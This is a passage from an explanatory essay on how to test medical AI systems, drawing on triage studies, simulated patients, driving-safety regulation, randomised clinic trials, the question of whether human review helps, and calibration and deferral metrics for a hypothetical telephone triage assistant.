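| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged patients in 33 of its 64 answers to emergency cases (51.6%), telling them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged patients in 83 of its 128 answers to cases where they could have stayed at home (64.8%), mostly by one level, but sent none of them to an emergency department.

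The figure for emergencies rests on only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, but of ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32. In an extra test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it made no such errors in 128 answers. Pooling all six emergencies gives 33 errors in 192 answers, or 17%. Depending on which of these emergencies were chosen, the figure could have been anywhere from 0% to 88%. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee objects that the 960 answers are not 960 separate tests, because most variations hardly affected the advice.

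The variants exposed some weaknesses. Where two levels were acceptable, adding a remark such as a friend's reassurance raised the share of answers that changed level from 3.3% to 13.3%. For a patient who had thought about taking an overdose, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette gave only symptoms, but in none when it added normal blood results. The blood results did not change the danger, and only a test that deliberately included irrelevant detail could have revealed the problem.

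Because ChatGPT Health could not ask the patients questions, this written test only partly simulated the telephone assistant's kind of work. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much that mattered. The researchers gave the plain version of each vignette to six newer models, but not to ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions. When the researchers reworded the vignettes as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, the rate was 50%. With the same rewording but a one-letter answer, it was 21%.

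All the prose answers counted as misses were placed in the 24-to-48-hour category, but many recommended same-day care and listed conditions for going straight to hospital. For the ketoacidosis case without blood results, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the prose answers made more urgent care depend on information the model had not been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. In a real conversation, the patient would have replied and the advice might have changed. The advice may also have differed somewhat between formats because the researchers collected a new answer for each one.

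Making a model choose from lettered options can also make it look worse. In another asthma case, which AI models wrote under a physician's direction, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 25 prose answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. The answer key for the original asthma case is also open to doubt. A physician on the research team did not agree that the patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department at once.

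So the 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency in real-world use, but the study was a good reason to examine asthma more closely. More recent models still miss some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

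### Fidelity and coverage

Fidelity is how closely a simulated case matches a real one in the features that affect performance. If an AI system answers patients' phone calls, an actor who types the symptoms is a low-fidelity test, even with a moving life story, because typing doesn't test the speech recognition. A recording of a flat voice over a bad connection might be a better test.

Coverage is how fully a test represents the situations the system will meet, with most weight on those that are common or dangerous. A test made up of two hundred well-acted heart attacks would have high fidelity but poor coverage, because it would leave out every other condition. TNO (2024), a Dutch research organisation that works on automated driving, determines a scenario's risk from how often it occurs and how severe the consequences are if the system mishandles it.

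The mix of cases also changes the overall score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies. A system that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% on these vignettes, and 5% on a telephone line where 5% of callers need emergency care.

A tester can correct for this by weighting the results. ChatGPT Health gave the right level in 66% of its answers to the clear vignettes. Suppose that of every 100 real users, 60 could stay at home, 25 should see a doctor within weeks, 13 within two days, and 2 need an emergency department:

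0.60 × 35.2% + 0.25 × 93.0% + 0.13 × 76.9% + 0.02 × 48.4% ≈ 55%

The weighted figure is more realistic, but it barely reflects the worst errors. If the system caught every emergency, the figure would rise by only one percentage point. The company therefore needs to include enough emergencies in the test to measure separately how often the system misses them, even though they would be rare on the line.

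### Choosing cases for the telephone assistant

A company can plan its coverage by listing the features of a call that might affect the advice and then combining them. Somebody then writes at least one case for each combination.

| Feature | Possible values | Cells so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Stay at home; see a doctor; emergency | 3 |
| Clarity of symptoms | Textbook; vague; pointing to the wrong illness | 9 |
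| Caller | The patient; a parent; an adult child of the patient; someone with little English | 36 |
| Distractor | None; false reassurance; an irrelevant detail | 108 |
| Main complaint | Twenty, such as chest pain, fever or a rash | 2,160 |

In one cell, the complaint is weakness, the case is an emergency, the symptoms are vague, the caller is the patient's adult child, and someone has offered false reassurance. A woman rings to say her father is "a bit off today" and dropped his cup at breakfast, but the neighbour thinks he slept badly. The assistant has to suspect a stroke, ask about his face and speech, and find out when he was last well. The actor mentions his slurred speech only if the assistant asks.

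Each new feature multiplies the number of cells by its number of values. For example, adding "calm or panicking" would double the 2,160 cells to 4,320. Testing the 2,160 cells would already take 1,080 hours, with three ten-minute calls per cell because a model's answers can vary. Some cells are impossible, such as a stroke that the patient can safely sleep off, but removing them would still leave too many.

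Software testers deal with the same growth by including every pair of values in at least one case. Twelve cases are enough to cover every pair for the first four features, and 80 are enough for all five. The 80 cases would show, for instance, whether the assistant struggles with vague symptoms from callers with little English. They could miss a fault that appears only when three values coincide, such as an emergency, vague symptoms and a reassuring neighbour.

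The company can add every combination where such a fault might kill someone. Each complaint has 36 emergency cells (3 × 4 × 3), so covering all of them for the five most dangerous complaints adds at most 180 cases. With the 80, that makes up to 260 cases and about 130 hours of calls. Choosing the features still requires judgement. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 16 versions of each vignette to detect bias and the effect of distracting remarks, and the design suited that purpose. For measuring missed emergencies, testing 16 different emergencies would have been far more useful than testing 16 versions of one.

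### Patients played by actors and by AI

Like real users, actors hesitate, sound frightened, talk over the assistant and react to a cold reply. But they are expensive and get tired. The AMIE study needed 318 conversations, or up to 106 hours of actors' time, to cover each case once with each candidate. Actors also drift from the script, so the tester has to train them and check recordings.

An AI patient is a language model instructed to play a particular person. It can hold thousands of conversations overnight, which makes large grids of cases practical. *SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing health chatbots in low- and middle-income countries, used more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages. Its simulated users are based on the people who would use the chatbots, and some are deliberately difficult. Tu and colleagues varied the personalities of AI patients and found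 that AMIE's diagnoses were worse when the patient had a poor command of English, an effect their study with actors was not designed to detect.

An AI patient can be too easy to interview. It may answer every question fully, remember dates perfectly and describe pain in textbook terms. It may also have the same tendencies as the system under test. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 served as a triage tool, as the patient and as one of the judges. If the model tends to treat a symptom as unimportant, the patient may not mention it, the tool may not ask about it, and the judge may not mark the omission as an error. As with AI judges, using models from different developers would reduce this risk.

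Another problem is that an AI system may have practised with the kind of patient simulator used to test it. Li and colleagues tested an AI audiologist that had trained by consulting an AI patient twice on each of 73 cases. The test used new cases but the same kind of AI patient, and the 17 humans it was compared with had no such practice. In SIM-UT, the developers revised the chatbots' instructions and the grading criteria over two to four rounds. This is a sensible way to find and fix faults, but the final score should come from new cases and preferably a patient simulator that the developers have never used.

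McKinney and colleagues say that simulated users typically need their own validation. The company could have actors and AI patients play the same 50 cases, then compare how much information each group volunteers, whether either group invents facts, and whether the assistant makes the same mistakes with both. Neither group can fully replace members of the public in testing. Oxford researchers found that simulated users did not predict how real people fared with the same systems.

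Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a cheaper compromise, in which the tester writes the patient's answers in advance and releases each one when the system asks for it. Every system then gets the same facts in the same words, with no second model to distort them. The method handles unexpected questions poorly. If the assistant asks whether the father can still hold a pen and the script has no answer, the tester has to improvise or reply "I don't know", and the assistant gains nothing from asking a good question.

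### Scenario tests for automated driving

Automated driving has the most developed system of this kind outside medicine. A scenario might be a car cutting in ahead on a motorway, with the gap, speeds and weather left for the tester to vary. France's transport directorate, DGITM (2025), describes a catalogue that should cover the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations, including about ten essential scenarios that every system must face. New scenarios come from experience on the road. The directorate also matches each family of scenarios to the methods that can test it.

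| Method | What it contributes | Counterpart for the telephone assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario catalogue | A shared list of situations to test | The grid of cases |
| Simulation | Thousands of variations, including crashes | AI patients |
| Track test | A real vehicle in a controlled situation | Actors who ring the real line |
| Road test | Situations that nobody wrote into the catalogue | Real callers, with a nurse listening |
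| Audit | A check on how the company finds and manages hazards | Inspection of how the company chooses cases, fixes faults and controls changes |

Comparing results from different methods can also expose errors. If a car brakes later on the track than it did in the simulation, the simulation is wrong, and so are the thousands of results that depend on it. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), new United Nations rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict criteria for credibility. A maker of medical AI that relies on AI patients could reasonably face the same requirement, but it would be harder to meet because nobody can measure how a frightened caller describes chest pain as exactly as engineers can measure braking distance.

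The rules require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, without reducing this to one number. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. This resembles Kane's approach to validity, with the manufacturer responsible for making every link in the argument explicit. Manufacturers must also monitor and report how their vehicles perform after release.

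A UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 as a global technical regulation and a separate UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, under which countries can recognise one another's approvals. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, while *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the UN Regulation. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), a period that was still running in early December. China's planned mandatory standard goes further towards fixed tests by adding standardised test scenarios to the UN's mix of methods. It was awaiting approval in June (Wang, 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*).

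Much of the practical detail was also unfinished in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide and how authorities should apply the rules consistently, with further revision expected in September. Until the authorities settle these points, two of them could reach different decisions on the same safety case.

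## Testing with real users and in real workplaces

Actors in a simulated case follow a script, but real users may leave out symptoms, misread the advice or ignore it. A system can therefore give correct answers when tested alone and still not help the people who use it. Testers have to watch what people do with the system to find out whether it helps them. Researchers have run such trials in several fields, including software development and education, but the examples here come from medicine.

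### The Oxford study

The clearest example is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues), a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and asked each to play the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions, and a participant's answer on conditions was marked correct if it included at least one from the list.

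Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
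| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models did much worse than the models did alone. In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group did about as well on the level of care but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's would have. The abstract understates this difference by describing chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both measures, when they were significantly worse at naming conditions.

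The first part of the loss, shown in the table, was that the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Participants then left at least half of those correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions from the bad.

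Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail, and one recommended both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

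Two participants described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. The first person had said that the headache began suddenly, the classic warning sign of such a bleed. The model was right to react to that detail, though Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* presents the different advice as a large effect of a small change in wording. The model should have asked the second person how the headache started. Even without that information, a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention because it could be meningitis.

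By the time a benchmark case reaches the model, somebody has already turned a person's experience into a medical description. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap". Doctors do this work by taking a history, and it accounts for much of diagnosis. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

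Exam questions and simulated patients would not have predicted the Oxford results. The models often scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants scored below 20%. AI-simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than people did, and struggled with different scenarios.

### Whether newer models would do better

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now several generations old. The participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 each. A person in real pain might try harder with the chatbot, or describe the symptoms less clearly than someone who can copy from a written scenario. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which a web search works fairly well.

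More medical knowledge would hardly have helped, since Llama 3 already named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time when it had the facts. To do better, a newer model would have to ask better questions and give advice that people can act on. Newer models may well do both, but nobody appears to have directly repeated the Oxford study with them.

The closest study is probably *SymptomAI* (2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five kinds of symptom conversation. It tests whether a chatbot told to ask follow-up questions produces a more accurate list of possible diagnoses than one that lets the user lead. That addresses the first problem in the Oxford study, where the model didn't receive the important facts. Users can still pick the wrong diagnosis from an accurate list, which was the second problem.

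*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares an ordinary chatbot with two that guide people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Google offered the study to 5,960 US adults through its health app. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and people who had them more often felt prepared and satisfied. But users' sense of being prepared is weak evidence that they are. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions. Testers should therefore record what users decide as well as whether they liked the product.

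Some users do benefit. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study in which patients who used an AI symptom checker became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Medical students can recognise a plausible diagnosis, but most callers can't, so a company should recruit testers who resemble its customers.

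### From past records to live use

A company can move towards live use in four steps. Each reveals faults that the earlier ones cannot.

| Step | What the tester does | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past records | Runs the system on old cases and compares its output with what happened | Poor accuracy on local cases, too many alerts | How people would respond to the output |
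| Shadow deployment | Runs the system on live cases but hides its output from the people who decide | Missing or late data, changes in the mix of cases | Whether staff would follow the advice, and whether patients would be better off |
| Supervised use | Lets people use the system while a professional watches and can step in | Misunderstandings, distress, openly dangerous advice | Rare failures, and whether the system improves on existing practice |
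| Randomised trial | Decides by chance which patients or staff get the system | Changes in decisions and outcomes | Harms too rare for the size of the trial, and effects in other places |

The first step includes local validation, which means checking the system on records from the place that will use it. The best-known example of the risk of skipping this involves an older kind of AI, a model that Epic, an American maker of electronic health records, sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By Epic's figures, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model would give the first a higher risk score 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

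In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in JAMA Internal Medicine that Epic's sepsis model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, based on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At a typical alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Part of the gap from Epic's own, higher figure probably came from different definitions of sepsis and of a timely prediction. Hundreds of hospitals had the model, and any of them could have run the same check on its own records without risk to a patient. Epic later began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it, as STAT reported in 2022.

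Old records are less useful for testing a system that holds conversations. If a nurse never asked a caller about breathlessness, the recording won't include what the caller would have said. Shadow deployment has the same limitation, because an assistant that listens silently to a nurse's calls can only judge the answers to the nurse's questions. Both steps work better for systems that work from documents. For example, an accounting firm could run a tax system on last year's returns and then silently on this year's, before any accountant saw its output.

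Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a shadow mode into AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and marks possible problems green, yellow or red. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. In shadow mode, the tool still produces alerts, but clinicians can't see them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the rest. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were behaving much like those who couldn't.

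Shadow mode gave Penda a comparison group, but staff had to sit with clinicians to find one reason red alerts went unresolved. The tool responded too slowly when many people used it at once, which earlier testing had not revealed. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and managers began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to about 20% where clinicians could see the alerts, and stayed at about 40% where they couldn't.

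The most informative example of supervised use is a study of AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot that Google had earlier tested with actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients of a Boston clinic chat with a version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each chat live and would stop it if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the advice could cause harm, but no chat had to be stopped. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which puts the number of patients at 98, adds that the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Chats could therefore contain errors without being stopped, and a hundred patients are too few to rule out a dangerous failure in one chat in fifty.

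The patients were also easier cases than the telephone assistant's callers would be. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health problems, pregnancy, and anybody who could not use a computer or whose main language was not English. AMIE's list included the diagnosis in the patient's records eight weeks later in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which was which rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinic's as similar in quality, but found the clinic's treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. But the clinicians had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so the study did not compare AMIE with clinicians working alone.

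### The Penda Health results

Penda has also supplied the best evidence on outcomes. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had AI Consult with 18,990 visits to clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reduction in treatment errors equals one error avoided in every 14 visits.

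These ratings have weaknesses. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was low, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. The doctors also saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, helped to analyse it and chose the doctors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had no answers from about 60% of patients.

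*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more rigorous trial of the same tool, AI Consult, at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learns something from the tool with one patient will still know it when treating the next. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

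Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (plausible range: 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably changed because the groups were unevenly spread. One clinic, for instance, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Neither result establishes that the tool helped or harmed patients.

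Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The result for treatment failures is compatible with anything from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes that the process improved but the outcome did not, and he takes the trial as a warning that better processes do not guarantee better care. He is right about the process, but his conclusion about the outcome is a little too strong because the trial does not rule out a benefit.

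A standard formula gives the number of patients a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂:

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 10,800 patients per group, more than twice as many as Penda's had, to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. It would need even more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. For deaths and hospital admissions, which were rarer, Agweyu and colleagues put the number at over 100,000. A company planning a trial of its telephone assistant should do this calculation first, or it may spend a year on a trial too small to give a clear answer.

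A 14-day measure also misses some benefits. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Penda clinician credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Finding the defect early may matter a great deal in later years without changing the average outcome at 14 days.

As in the Oxford study, much of the system's good advice did not benefit the people using it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's decision about how far to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases.

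### The human, the system and the two together

A full evaluation tests people alone, the system alone, and the two together on the same cases. People and the system together can do worse than either alone, as they did in the Oxford study when the task was to name a relevant condition.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives an example of clearly useful help from AI. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered 736 questions between them, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from CORA, an AI system.

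| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after the doctors received CORA's help. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, a net gain of 87. Reporting only the two percentages would have left out the 23 new errors. If those errors were missed melanomas and the 110 corrections were mild rashes, the doctors would have been better off without help. Because everyone answered alone first, some of the changes may also have come from a second look at the question.

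A crossover trial avoids that problem. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 101 doctors worked on cases with and without AI, as randomly assigned, and the same scoring system graded their answers and those of AI models working alone. The researchers also compared answers by whether the doctor had actually used AI, but they treated that comparison as exploratory. Doctors may turn to AI for the hardest cases, or the most skilled doctors may use it most, so something other than the AI could explain a difference between users and non-users. The fair comparison is between the randomly assigned groups, including doctors who had AI but didn't use it.

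The right comparison depends on how the company's telephone assistant will be used. If callers will use it without a nurse on the line, the company should compare them with callers who do whatever they do now. If it will advise nurses, the company should compare nurses who have it with nurses who don't. Studies usually compare the assistant alone with a nurse alone, which doesn't show whether callers would do better with it than they do now, or whether it helps nurses.

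### Whether human review makes results worse

Many proposals for AI in medicine rely on a doctor to check the system's work. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and colleagues argued in JAMA that this safeguard may soon do harm. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* claims that AI already equals or beats doctors at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. It predicts that the gap will grow because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it lose skills. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, a human who corrects it will introduce more errors than they remove.

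The last step is a matter of arithmetic. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and overturns 1% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 9. If the AI is wrong in only 1 of 1,000, the reviewer removes half an error on average and adds about ten. At these rates, review adds more errors than it removes once the AI's error rate falls below about 2%.

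The argument is sound in principle, and there is some evidence for it. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of radiologists and one of physicians, in which people with AI did little or no better than people without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. But the conclusion depends on the values of e, c and w in real practice, which are largely unknown. The calculation also counts all errors equally. A nurse who catches one missed heart attack but sends nine people to needless appointments adds more errors than she removes, yet most callers would still want her there. A company could also limit what the reviewer may change, for instance by letting the nurse make the assistant's advice more urgent but not less.

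The first step is the weakest because the article relies heavily on simulated cases. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the claim therefore "remains unproven", as Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. Emanuel agrees that few of the studies took place in real clinics, and attributes this to a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. In the Boston study, which did take place in a real clinic, AMIE's diagnoses were about as good as the clinicians', but its treatment plans were less practical. That version of AMIE ran on a 2025 model. Newer models may do better, but this still has to be shown with patients. Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, who co-wrote the article, also have money at stake. Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online.

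The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors and so has its own interest in the outcome, issued a framework the same week that keeps doctors at the centre of care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. That question appeals to intuition and doesn't address the arithmetic. His better point is that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. If the job includes weighing a patient's wishes and taking responsibility for the decision, a system could win at all five tasks without showing that it can do the job. But this doesn't show that a doctor's review improves performance on those tasks.

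A trial could show, for one task at a time, whether AI is as safe as a clinician. For a low-risk task such as renewing routine prescriptions, researchers could randomly assign requests to AI alone, a clinician alone, or AI with a clinician's review, and then count harmful errors in each group. The clinician-only group is essential because, as Emanuel concedes, nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients.

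## Whether a system knows the limits of its knowledge

A professional who is rarely wrong but always sounds certain can do more harm than a less accurate one who admits doubt. Suppose two telephone assistants take 1,000 calls each. Assistant A gives wrong advice in 50 of them and sounds equally sure every time. Assistant B would be wrong in 100, but it passes 200 calls it is unsure about to a nurse, including 80 of the 100 it would get wrong. If the nurse corrects nine in ten of those 80 errors, 28 of B's callers get wrong advice, compared with 50 of A's. Those 28 are the eight whose errors the nurse missed and the 20 whose calls B didn't pass on.

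With A, the nurse would have to choose at random which calls to check. If she checked 200, she would come across about ten errors and correct nine, leaving 41. Checking only doubtful calls also limits the harm a reviewer can do, because she can't overturn good advice in the other 800. But if nobody takes the doubtful calls, B is more dangerous than A.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If an assistant gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 75 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. To measure calibration over a whole test, testers usually group the answers by confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

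ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

For the single group of 100 answers, ECE is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15. Suppose the assistant also gives 300 answers with 60% confidence, and 180 of those are right. Confidence matches accuracy in that group, so the overall ECE falls to 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. This figure looks good, but the assistant is still overconfident in the answers that callers are most likely to trust.

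The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the 100 answers:

Brier score = 0.75 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.25 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.0075 + 0.2025 = 0.21

If the assistant had given 75% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.1875. But a nurse could not use a flat 75% to decide which answers to check. A more useful assistant might give 100% confidence to 50 answers, all of them correct, and 50% to another 50, of which 25 are correct. Its accuracy is still 75% and its ECE still zero, but its Brier score is 0.125, and the nurse can skip checking the 50 answers given with 100% confidence.

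This ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. McKinney and colleagues point out that the Brier score combines discrimination with calibration, while ECE does not measure it. In a small study posted on a forum, *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, GPT-4o had the best ECE only because its confidence and accuracy were both flat and happened to match.

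### Calibration on an orthopaedic exam

In *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 702 text-only questions from a website that surgeons use to prepare for exams. For 400 of the questions, they then showed the model its own answer and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 1. They ran Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking.

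| Model | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.023 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4, extended thinking | 0.040 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.044 | 0.132 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.054 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o | 0.062 | 0.143 |
| o3 | 0.181 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4 | 0.214 | 0.281 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.348 | 0.358 |

GPT-4 was badly overconfident and answered only 69.7% of the 702 questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model, at 93.6%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was almost as high as GPT-4's, at 0.181. The paper describes o3's calibration as moderately poor but does not specify whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. Overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of answers that are wrong, which for o3 was about 0.064, so most of its ECE must come from underconfidence. That would lead to some needless checking in a hospital, whereas GPT-4's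 overconfidence would let errors through.

If o3 had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE and Brier score would both have been about 0.064, better than its actual scores. A very accurate system can therefore score better on both measures by never expressing doubt. Machine learning researchers often treat an ECE below 0.15 as acceptable, though *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025) notes that medicine has no official threshold. A model that was right 94% of the time and never expressed doubt would easily meet the 0.15 limit. Testers should therefore include questions hard enough to produce many errors, and report how confident the system was when it was wrong.

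### The trade-off in deferral

Deferral means declining to answer or handing a case to a human. Testers describe it with two figures: coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers, and accuracy on those cases. A system that answers only when its confidence is above some threshold can usually become more accurate by raising the threshold, at the price of answering less. These are the results that Assistant B might produce under four policies:

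| Policy | Calls answered | Accuracy on those calls | Errors the nurse never sees | Needless referrals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer every call | 1,000 | 90.0% | 100 | 0 |
| Refer doubtful calls | 800 | 97.5% | 20 | 120 |
| Refer at the slightest doubt | 400 | 98.8% | 5 | 505 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | none to measure | 0 | 900 |
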